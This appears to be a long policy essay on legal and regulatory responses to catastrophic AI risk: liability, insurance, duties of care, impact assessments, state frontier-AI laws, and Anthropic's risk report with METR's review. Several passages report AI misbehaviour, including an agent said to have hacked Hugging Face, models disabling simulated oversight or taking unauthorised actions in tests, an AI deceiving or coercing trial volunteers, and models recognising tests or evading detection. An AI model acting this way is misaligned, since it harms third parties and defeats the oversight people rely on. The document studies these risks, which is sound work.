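Reasonable care can require more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about cargo lost from a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. A $500 radio that removes a 1% chance of losing $200,000 of cargo prevents $2,000 of expected loss, so a reasonable owner would buy it.

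An AI developer therefore can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing out that its rivals' are just as weak. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, may already have legal force because courts can treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. A judge could still find that a developer that followed such a standard did too little.

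To prove a design defect, claimants usually describe a safer design that the company could have used at an acceptable cost. American courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let defect claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, and the parties later settled. The EU is further along, although it abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Its revised law on defective products covers software from 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove.

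Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This gives it a reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does, as well as to take precautions, because doing less is the only way to avoid the risk that precautions leave.

### The people suing over chatbots

OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one of the best known, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued for negligence and defective design. They said ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. In such cases the injury is clear, but lawyers can argue for years about what caused it.

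A state that sues under its consumer protection law can generally win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused any particular death. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits of this kind against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September.

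OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. That point has some force, because a court order against OpenAI would not change other companies' chatbots. But a large case can influence other firms indirectly. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) describes an $18 billion settlement in August in which Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures did not bind Meta's competitors, so it quickly urged them to adopt similar ones.

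The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can act against deceptive practices and unfair ones, which include practices "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, so it can act before anyone is harmed. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, so it obtains an order and fines any later breach.

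These cases can change how agreeable a chatbot is, how it responds to a suicidal user and what its maker tells parents. They can also reveal internal test results, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents from the other. They have much less effect on a model that has no customers, with one possible exception. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands would limit OpenAI's work on models that improve themselves until it can show that those models share human values. Such a limit would address catastrophic risk directly, but it would be difficult to obtain because judges normally fit an order to the violation they have found, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with automated AI research.

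The escapes of summer 2026 fit tort law better. When OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, the victim was a company that had agreed to nothing and could identify who was responsible. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, published a draft CLAIM Act in October that would make it easier for such third parties to sue AI developers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a Republican bill that would have given developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in exchange for disclosing how they train and specify their models. ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that obeying a federal safety regime should create neither immunity nor a presumption against liability. Disclosure is useful, but a shield would reduce the pressure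 on developers to act on what the disclosures show.

### Why a company would pay only 1% of a catastrophe

Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It therefore bears 1% of the expected harm, and everyone else bears the rest.

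Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it lacks the money to pay what a court could award. The table keeps the probability at 1% and varies the size of the harm.

| Harm | Expected harm | Company's expected payment | Share it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
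| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has less financial reason to buy safeguards. If a $2 billion safeguard would halve the 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it would save the public $50 billion in expected harm. It would save a company worth $100 billion only $500 million in expected payments, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. A company worth $1 trillion would save $5 billion and would buy the safeguard, but not if it cost $6 billion.

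In the extreme case of human extinction, tort law adds no incentive for a company to prevent the harm. No claimant or court would remain, so the company could expect never to pay damages, whatever the law said. Its staff would still have a real incentive to prevent extinction, because their own lives would be at stake.

Easier rules of proof would not close this gap. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, drafted a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, which the institute considers an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Developers could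 not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own, and those that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

This is a good answer to the problem of proof. For disasters in the low billions, it might determine whether claimants receive full compensation or none. In a $10 trillion disaster, claimants would win more easily but still recover only 1% of their losses. The draft also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, so a developer with a more efficient training method could fall outside it.

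### Punishing the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the solvency problem. Because courts cannot collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, he would have them add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that show the company was risking such a catastrophe. The added payments would account for the catastrophe that could have happened.

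In one of Weil's examples, an AI system that runs a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. A court can compensate them in full, but the accident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same fault might have done far more damage, and the developer could not have been sure that this one would cause only small-scale harm.

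The size of the award depends on how likely the warning accident is. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $50 million accident with the same underlying cause. If the company could pay only $100 billion after a catastrophe, no court could collect the other $9.9 trillion.

Expected uncollectable harm = 0.0001 × $9.9 trillion = $990 million

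Punitive damages after the smaller accident = $990 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.9 billion

A company worth $100 billion could pay $9.9 billion, so it would take the whole risk into account in advance. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the same calculation would give $990 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Weil's remedy therefore works best for unlikely catastrophes that usually follow smaller accidents.

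Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and a legislature would have to change that rule to allow them without it, as Weil proposes. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion would be 198 times compensation of $50 million, and a legislature couldn't simply overrule the Court's constitutional limit. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. They would have no reliable basis for the estimate (Knightian uncertainty), so two honest juries could differ by a factor of a thousand.

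Loss of control poses a further problem for the remedy, which assumes that small accidents will reveal which systems are dangerous. The systems most able to cause a catastrophe may be the ones best at avoiding detection until then. Huge awards would also give companies a strong reason to settle quietly or hide incidents. Weil's proposal is still the most direct attempt to make tort law deal with catastrophic AI risk, and its arithmetic is sound where warnings are common. But it needs a separate duty to report incidents and another rule for disasters that come without warning.

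### How nuclear power got insurance

Insurance can make more money available than the company itself has. The usual precedent is nuclear power, whose early American investors would not build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, identifies the features worth copying for AI:

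- Liability is strict, so victims of a serious accident don't have to prove fault.
- Liability is exclusive. Claims go to the reactor's operator and its insurance, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Lawyers call this channelling.
- The law caps the total.
- Operators must carry insurance.

In 1957 private insurers could offer $60 million of cover, and the government promised another $500 million as a backstop. Today operators buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident caused more damage than that, every reactor owner would contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any loss above that.

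American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells all of this liability cover, also sends specialised engineers to inspect reactors and make recommendations to the operators. The industry also supervises itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it created after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Trout recounts a case in which a utility's managers ignored warnings, so the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

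Trout would apply a similar scheme to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Compulsory insurance would also counter a winner's curse, in which the developers that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. They would have to pay premiums now for a risk they expect never to materialise.

The weak point is the cap on liability. Kierans and colleagues note that capping liability doesn't limit the harm, and Japan's government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost over ¥20 trillion, several times what the American fund could pay. Trout thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than take more care, and considers this a reason to keep the cap lower. But if an activity might cause a $10 trillion disaster, the public may be better off with less of it. A $200 billion policy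 would raise the covered share of such a disaster's cost from 1% to 2%. It would also be 400 times the private cover on a reactor site, and no insurer has ever offered that much for a single risk.

Losses from AI are also hard to spread across policyholders. Premiums from a hundred reactors can pay for an accident at one, because a fault in one reactor leaves the others running. But copies of an AI model share the same faults and could fail in thousands of places at once. For risks that no private insurer could bear, Trout suggested in a companion paper that the government indemnify developers and charge them fees based on surveys of experts about the danger. The fees would put a price on risks up to and including extinction, but they would depend on the kind of expert survey that critics of extinction warnings already distrust.

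### When insurance makes people safer

Insurance can also make people less careful because the insurer will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when an insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

Trout first looks for reasons companies take too little care without insurance, such as being judgment-proof, racing for market share or expecting a government bailout. The stronger these reasons are, the more an insurer could increase their care. Trout then asks whether the insurer would do so. It can leave part of each loss with the customer, price each customer's risk separately, inspect, and refuse cover to anyone who ignores its conditions. All of this costs money, and an insurer that fears losing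 customers to a laxer competitor may not do it.

Trout concludes that insurance does the most good against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, a description that fits frontier AI well. Customers can stop buying an unsafe product, which puts some pressure on its maker, but bystanders have no such influence. Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear by itself and proposes a narrow legal requirement. A few major developers would have to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. The law would forbid developers to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, because then nobody outside the company would check its work.

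A single compulsory insurer has no need to attract customers with easy terms. It could also make the $2 billion safeguard a condition of cover. With a $200 billion policy and a 1% risk, the fair premium would be about $2 billion. Halving the risk would cut that by $1 billion, which is too little for the developer to pay for the safeguard voluntarily. But the insurer would save $1 billion in expected claims without paying for the safeguard, so it would have a reason to require it.

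Sceptics of insurance point to insurers that underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and conceal information. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew discouraging lessons for AI from cyber insurance. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and loss of control over AI has caused none on a large scale. Nuclear insurers handled the same problem by having engineers model how an accident could develop, but they understood reactors far better than anyone understands frontier models. A government agency had also licensed the plants they insured. Trout does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation, and the nuclear record gives no reason to treat it as one.

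### A duty that applies before anyone is hurt

In September 2026 Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that the government could enforce in advance. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, 2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. A developer could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model.

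Ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care, but nobody can enforce that duty until a lack of care has injured someone. A duty enforceable in advance can require precautions that neither damages nor insurance would make profitable. Under Hand's formula, the $2 billion safeguard is clearly reasonable, however little the company could pay in damages, because it prevents $50 billion of expected harm.

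It still needs someone to estimate the risk, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". An auditor could compare a developer's safeguards against weight theft or help with bioweapons to known good practice. But good practice may not be enough to prevent loss of control, and the tugboat case suggests that following it would not excuse the developer. A court might then have to conclude that the only reasonable step was not to use the model, and judges would hesitate to rule that way without clear instructions from Congress.

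The politics were unfavourable too. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Stan noted in mid-September that the three had published no text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a new law.

The SAFE AI Act relies on penalties rather than damages. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office mentions no new right for victims to sue and no change in what they would have to prove. One advantage of penalties is that the government can impose them when a company breaks a rule, whether or not anyone is harmed. The bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so a state could still adopt strict liability.

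### Suing the developer in the test case

Nobody could bring an ordinary injury claim in the test case, because the model has taken unauthorised actions only in tests, and courts do not normally compensate people for a risk of future harm. A state or the FTC could act if the developer had publicly described its models as reliably under control, because the test results would suggest that the statement was misleading. The developer would then probably make a more cautious statement.

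If the model later hurt someone on a scale that a court could handle, the test results would show that the developer had foreseen the danger. That would make negligence much easier to prove and might justify punitive damages. This gives the developer a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to run fewer tests or write less down. To prevent developers from testing or recording less, the law would have to require them to test and keep records.

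Under Trout's scheme, the developer would have to show the results to its insurer, which could refuse cover until the developer restricted what the model could access. The developer would lose less by waiting, because the rival would belong to the same mutual and face the same terms when its own model reached that stage. The developer's competitors would help set those terms, and they would have a financial reason to prevent an accident and a commercial reason to slow the leader down.

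The Senate's duty of care would apply most directly, because the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps while the model was still working on its successor. That assumes the final text covered internal use, since the reported versions referred to products and releases. The Secretary would also need to know there was a reason to ask, and in the test case only the developer has seen the results.

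## Environmental impact statements and company risk reports

Lawsuits usually reveal a developer's test results only after someone has been harmed, but impact-assessment law requires such information to be disclosed before a project goes ahead. The first such national law was the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Most other countries have since imitated it in some form. AI companies that publish risk reports about their own models do something similar, partly by choice and partly because American states have begun to require it.

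### How an impact statement works

NEPA covers "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", such as building a dam or permitting a mine on public land. The agency in charge first decides whether the project needs a full environmental impact statement. Routine decisions are exempt. If it is unclear whether a project needs a full statement, the agency writes a shorter assessment, and it can stop there if it finds no significant impact.

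For a full statement, the agency publishes a draft covering the expected effects, ways to reduce them, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Anyone may comment, and the agency answers the comments in a final version before it decides. The EPA also reviews other agencies' statements and publishes its opinion.

Opponents can then ask a federal court to review the statement. Judges check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its reasoning. If it did not, they usually send the work back to the agency. Agencies win most of these cases, including 71% of the substantive NEPA cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, according to NAEP, an association of environmental professionals.

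The agency has no duty to choose the safest option. It can find that one route for a motorway would spare a wetland and then build the other. Defenders of NEPA say that officials who must write down alternatives often find a better one, and that a project's opponents gain facts and time to organise. Critics point to the delay. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, calculated in 2020 that a full statement took four and a half years on average and ran to more than 600 pages. In 2023, Congress set a general limit of two years and 150 pages.

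### How the law treats an unlikely catastrophe

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to describe the worst case and its probability when they lacked essential information and could not get it at a tolerable cost. A federal appeals court applied this rule in 1983 to a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay, although such a spill was unlikely.

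Agencies complained that the worst-case rule had no stopping point, because an opponent could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced it with a rule that required agencies to admit what they did not know, explain why it mattered, and summarise the credible evidence. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophic effects, but only if the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence and did not rest on "pure conjecture".

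The change would matter a good deal for loss of control of AI. Under the 1978 rule, an agency would have had to describe human extinction and estimate its probability. Under the 1986 rule, it would have to discuss the experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight, because those are credible evidence for one step towards loss of control. It could leave out later steps that nobody has observed. The 1986 rule sensibly filters out fantasies, but it favours dangers that scientists have already studied. Evidence about a new technology may be missing because nobody has looked for it.

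The Supreme Court accepted the new rule in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service expected the resort to shrink the local mule deer herd by up to 15%, while state officials feared it would shrink the herd by half. The justices held unanimously that the Service needed neither a worst-case analysis nor a finished plan to protect the deer. They wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action" and that the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd.

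NEPA became narrower still in 2025. In April the Council withdrew its rules, including the clause on unlikely catastrophes, so each agency now decides under its own procedures whether to study them. In May the Supreme Court held that the agency approving a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Court also held that judges should defer substantially to agencies about how far a review should extend. An agency that approves a power line to a data centre would therefore almost certainly not have to consider what the AI models trained there might do.

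### The lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner had already tried to use NEPA against a catastrophic risk. In March 2008 they asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists collide subatomic particles. The court's order in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) lists the three disasters they feared: the collisions might create a "strangelet" that converted the Earth into matter like itself, a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, or a magnetic monopole that set off another runaway reaction. They argued that the American agencies helping to pay for the collider should have written an environmental impact statement first.

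CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, had written a safety review of its own machine. The review concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. Its main argument was that cosmic rays, often with more energy than the collider could produce, have hit the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. No comparable evidence exists for AI, because frontier models have no natural equivalent with such a long record.

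Even so good an argument might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who used the collider as their main example in a 2010 paper, split the probability of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument in the safety review gives a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the risk from a flawed argument alone is one in ten million, a hundred times the review's figure. The physicists could answer that they had several separate arguments, including one based on the survival of very dense stars, and that these were unlikely to all be wrong.

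The court dismissed the case without weighing any of this. It held that the American contribution was not a "major Federal action", a test based on money and control. The United States had paid $531 million of a stated construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9%. Earlier courts had found shares of 10%, 6% and 1.6% too small. The agencies had also helped to build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets, but they had no vote on CERN's council and no say in how CERN ran the machine. The supposed danger that the machine might destroy the Earth made no difference to this test.

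Sancho and Wagner also invoked Europe's precautionary principle, which the judge set aside because it was not part of American law. She acknowledged a complex debate among scientists but wrote that Congress had not passed NEPA to let that debate "proceed in federal court". By the time she ruled, CERN had already sent the first beams around the ring.

A judge has used NEPA to stop an experiment whose risks were speculative, in a case where a federal agency was clearly responsible for it. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health approved a University of California plan to spray crops with genetically engineered bacteria to see whether they would protect the plants from frost. Although nobody had been harmed, the judge halted the trial in 1984 because the agency had barely examined whether the bacteria could spread. An appeals court largely agreed the next year, and the scientists carried out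 the trial in 1987 after further review. An American agency had approved this experiment, whereas the collider belonged to CERN. Frontier developers are closer to CERN's position because they are private companies that mostly do not need federal approval to train or use a model.

### Who can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened?

Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010, when the collider had been running for months. This time the judges relied on standing, the rule that a person needs a personal stake in a dispute to bring it to a federal court. In Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), they applied the usual three requirements:

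- The person must have suffered an injury or face a credible threat of one.
- The defendant's conduct must be the cause.
- A court order must be likely to help.

Wagner met none of the three requirements. The opinion, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), describes the claim as "speculative fear of future harm". The judges added that an American impact statement would not have changed anything at CERN, which had never been properly served and was not a party to the lawsuit. The opinion does not bind later courts, but the same appeals court still applies these requirements strictly. In March 2026 it turned away two Californian cities that objected to new flight procedures (ELR, *City of Culver City v. Federal Aviation Administration*, 2026). In April it dismissed a suit against the EPA by children who argued that the way officials discount future climate damage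 discriminates against the young and future generations. The panel again found none of the three requirements met, according to Adler's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026).

Some future injuries are enough for standing, however. In 2006 an environmental group challenged exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that depletes ozone. Experts put each person's added lifetime risk of skin cancer at between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the court could expect about 2.5 to 3.9 extra cancers among them. The court found that this was enough for standing, although nobody could identify which members would get cancer.

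The same calculation would work less well for loss of control. If the yearly risk of a disaster that killed everyone were 1 in 1,000, the expected number of deaths among those members would be 500 a year, far more than in the pesticide case. But the pesticide would almost certainly give a few of them cancer, whereas in 999 years out of 1,000 no disaster would happen. The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured this risk (it is a case of Knightian uncertainty), and a judge could call any figure speculative. Evidence that a particular model had escaped a testing environment would make the threat more credible than strangelets ever were.

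Congress can't solve this simply by giving everyone a right to sue, because the Supreme Court treats a concrete injury as a constitutional requirement. A state attorney general enforcing state law in that state's courts does not face the same obstacle. For a danger without victims, a law that relies on a public enforcer is much more practical than one that relies on injured citizens to sue.

### What the state laws require

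Three states have taken that approach. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York passed its RAISE Act in December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and complained that Congress had not acted (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

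SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must follow their own framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and it covers a model evading its developer's control.

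Some of these duties apply before release. A developer's framework must cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The table compares the three laws with NEPA.

| | NEPA | State frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
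| Trigger | A major federal action | A large developer with a model above a computing threshold |
| Author | The agency, often with material from the applicant | The developer |
| Comparison of alternatives | Required | Not required |
| Public comment before the decision | Usually | No |
| Outside check | Other agencies and the courts | State officials, plus an independent auditor in Illinois |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone with standing | The state attorney general |
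| Duty to choose the safest option | No | No |

California and New York could have modeled their AI laws on their own environmental review laws, which date from the 1970s and go further than NEPA. Those laws generally require agencies to reduce serious harm where feasible. The AI laws do not require developers to do so.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the disclosure approach. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and then checks what they report. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for later laws. John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The idea is spreading, with similar bills in Michigan and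 Massachusetts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published frameworks, even though the federal government opposes state regulation.

The weakness is that the developer writes the standard that the state then enforces. Suppose one developer promises to stop using a model that fails a safety test, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both keep using a model that fails, only the first has broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise developers to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint of this kind that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made in October. Anthropic had added a separate "frontier compliance framework" to its older safety policy, and Calvin said that the new document was weaker and contained no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary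 for flexibility, and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

The Illinois audit addresses part of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires an audit. An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised, but can do much less about a developer that promised very little. Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who reported. This channel may reveal more than the audit, since employees know about results that are not in any framework.

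Another problem is which models and companies the law covers. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and most of the Claude models of 2026 reportedly took fewer. But the law also counts operations used in reinforcement learning and other later training, which may bring some of those models above the threshold. Carnegie lists which companies to cover among the first decisions California has to make.

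### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the company's own safety policy, is 186 pages long. It covers models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. The report resembles an impact statement that a mining company has written about its own mine, because Anthropic is assessing its own models.

Anthropic makes eight claims in its case on misalignment, meaning models that act against human intentions. It claims, for example, that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that severe faults affecting a model's behaviour everywhere would probably have shown up. If such a fault did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests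 more often than it believes.

The report is fairly candid and discloses problems that few mining companies would volunteer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap in its automated filters that it had missed for eleven months. The section headings that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Risk Report* include an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. However, none of the eight claims compares using Model 2 with using a weaker model, a comparison that would be the centre of the document under NEPA.

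Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, to review the case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

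So METR agreed with the rating but not with much of the argument for it. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if the models are just not capable enough to be dangerous, the rating stops being reassuring once they are, and capabilities are growing quickly. The assessment was a month old when Anthropic published it, and the company had released Claude Opus 5 after the cut-off date.

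The collider formula shows why METR's doubts about the methods matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a risk report supports an estimate of 0.1%, but there is a 20% chance that its methods would miss a serious fault, in which case the risk is 2%. The total risk is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%, nearly five times the estimate. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published a figure that could replace the 20%.

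The review had weaker terms than an official one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed parts of it, whereas a federal agency can't stop the EPA from criticising its impact statement. Anthropic didn't use either power, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

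METR had better access for its next study, which examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how a company automates its research could intensify the race that the account is meant to make safer. NEPA has exceptions for secrets too. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the Navy avoid publishing a statement that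 would have revealed whether it stored nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. But Anthropic's evidence is being kept secret by a company rather than an elected government, although METR could at least disclose that evidence had been removed.

Outside review seems to improve these documents. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In a March review of an earlier report on sabotage, METR (2026) mainly objected that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic included that limitation in August. This process is rather like public comment on a draft, except that Anthropic chose the commenter and had usually started using the model before the comments arrived.

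### Votes against data centres

Ordinary environmental harm provokes a much stronger public reaction than these reports do. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

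These harms have victims who can show a court a bill or a noise reading. Someone who lives next to a data centre could easily establish standing over its diesel generators, but probably not over the AI models it runs. In Wilson's terms, neighbours bear a concentrated cost, which gives them a reason to organise that the potential victims of a catastrophe lack. Federal environmental review is of limited help to them because most data centres are on private land. An executive order of July 2025 also directed agencies to presume that federal funding does not make a data centre a major federal action if it covers less than half the cost.

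A local ban probably does little about catastrophic risk, because training a dangerous model may need only a small part of the country's computing power. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for chips sold in 2023, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

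With 30,000 chips, the training run takes about 96 days and 42 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus, which could power more than 700,000 such chips, could in principle finish it in four days. If one town refuses a campus, the developer can build it in another county or abroad and use its existing sites for the training run in the meantime.

Widespread refusals might have a larger effect by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, which could slow the whole industry. But scarcity affects medical research and safety testing as well as risky experiments, and a developer would probably cut its least profitable uses first, which are unlikely to include using AI to build better AI. Local votes can protect neighbours from a real nuisance, but they mostly move construction elsewhere rather than restrain frontier AI.

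### The test case in an impact assessment

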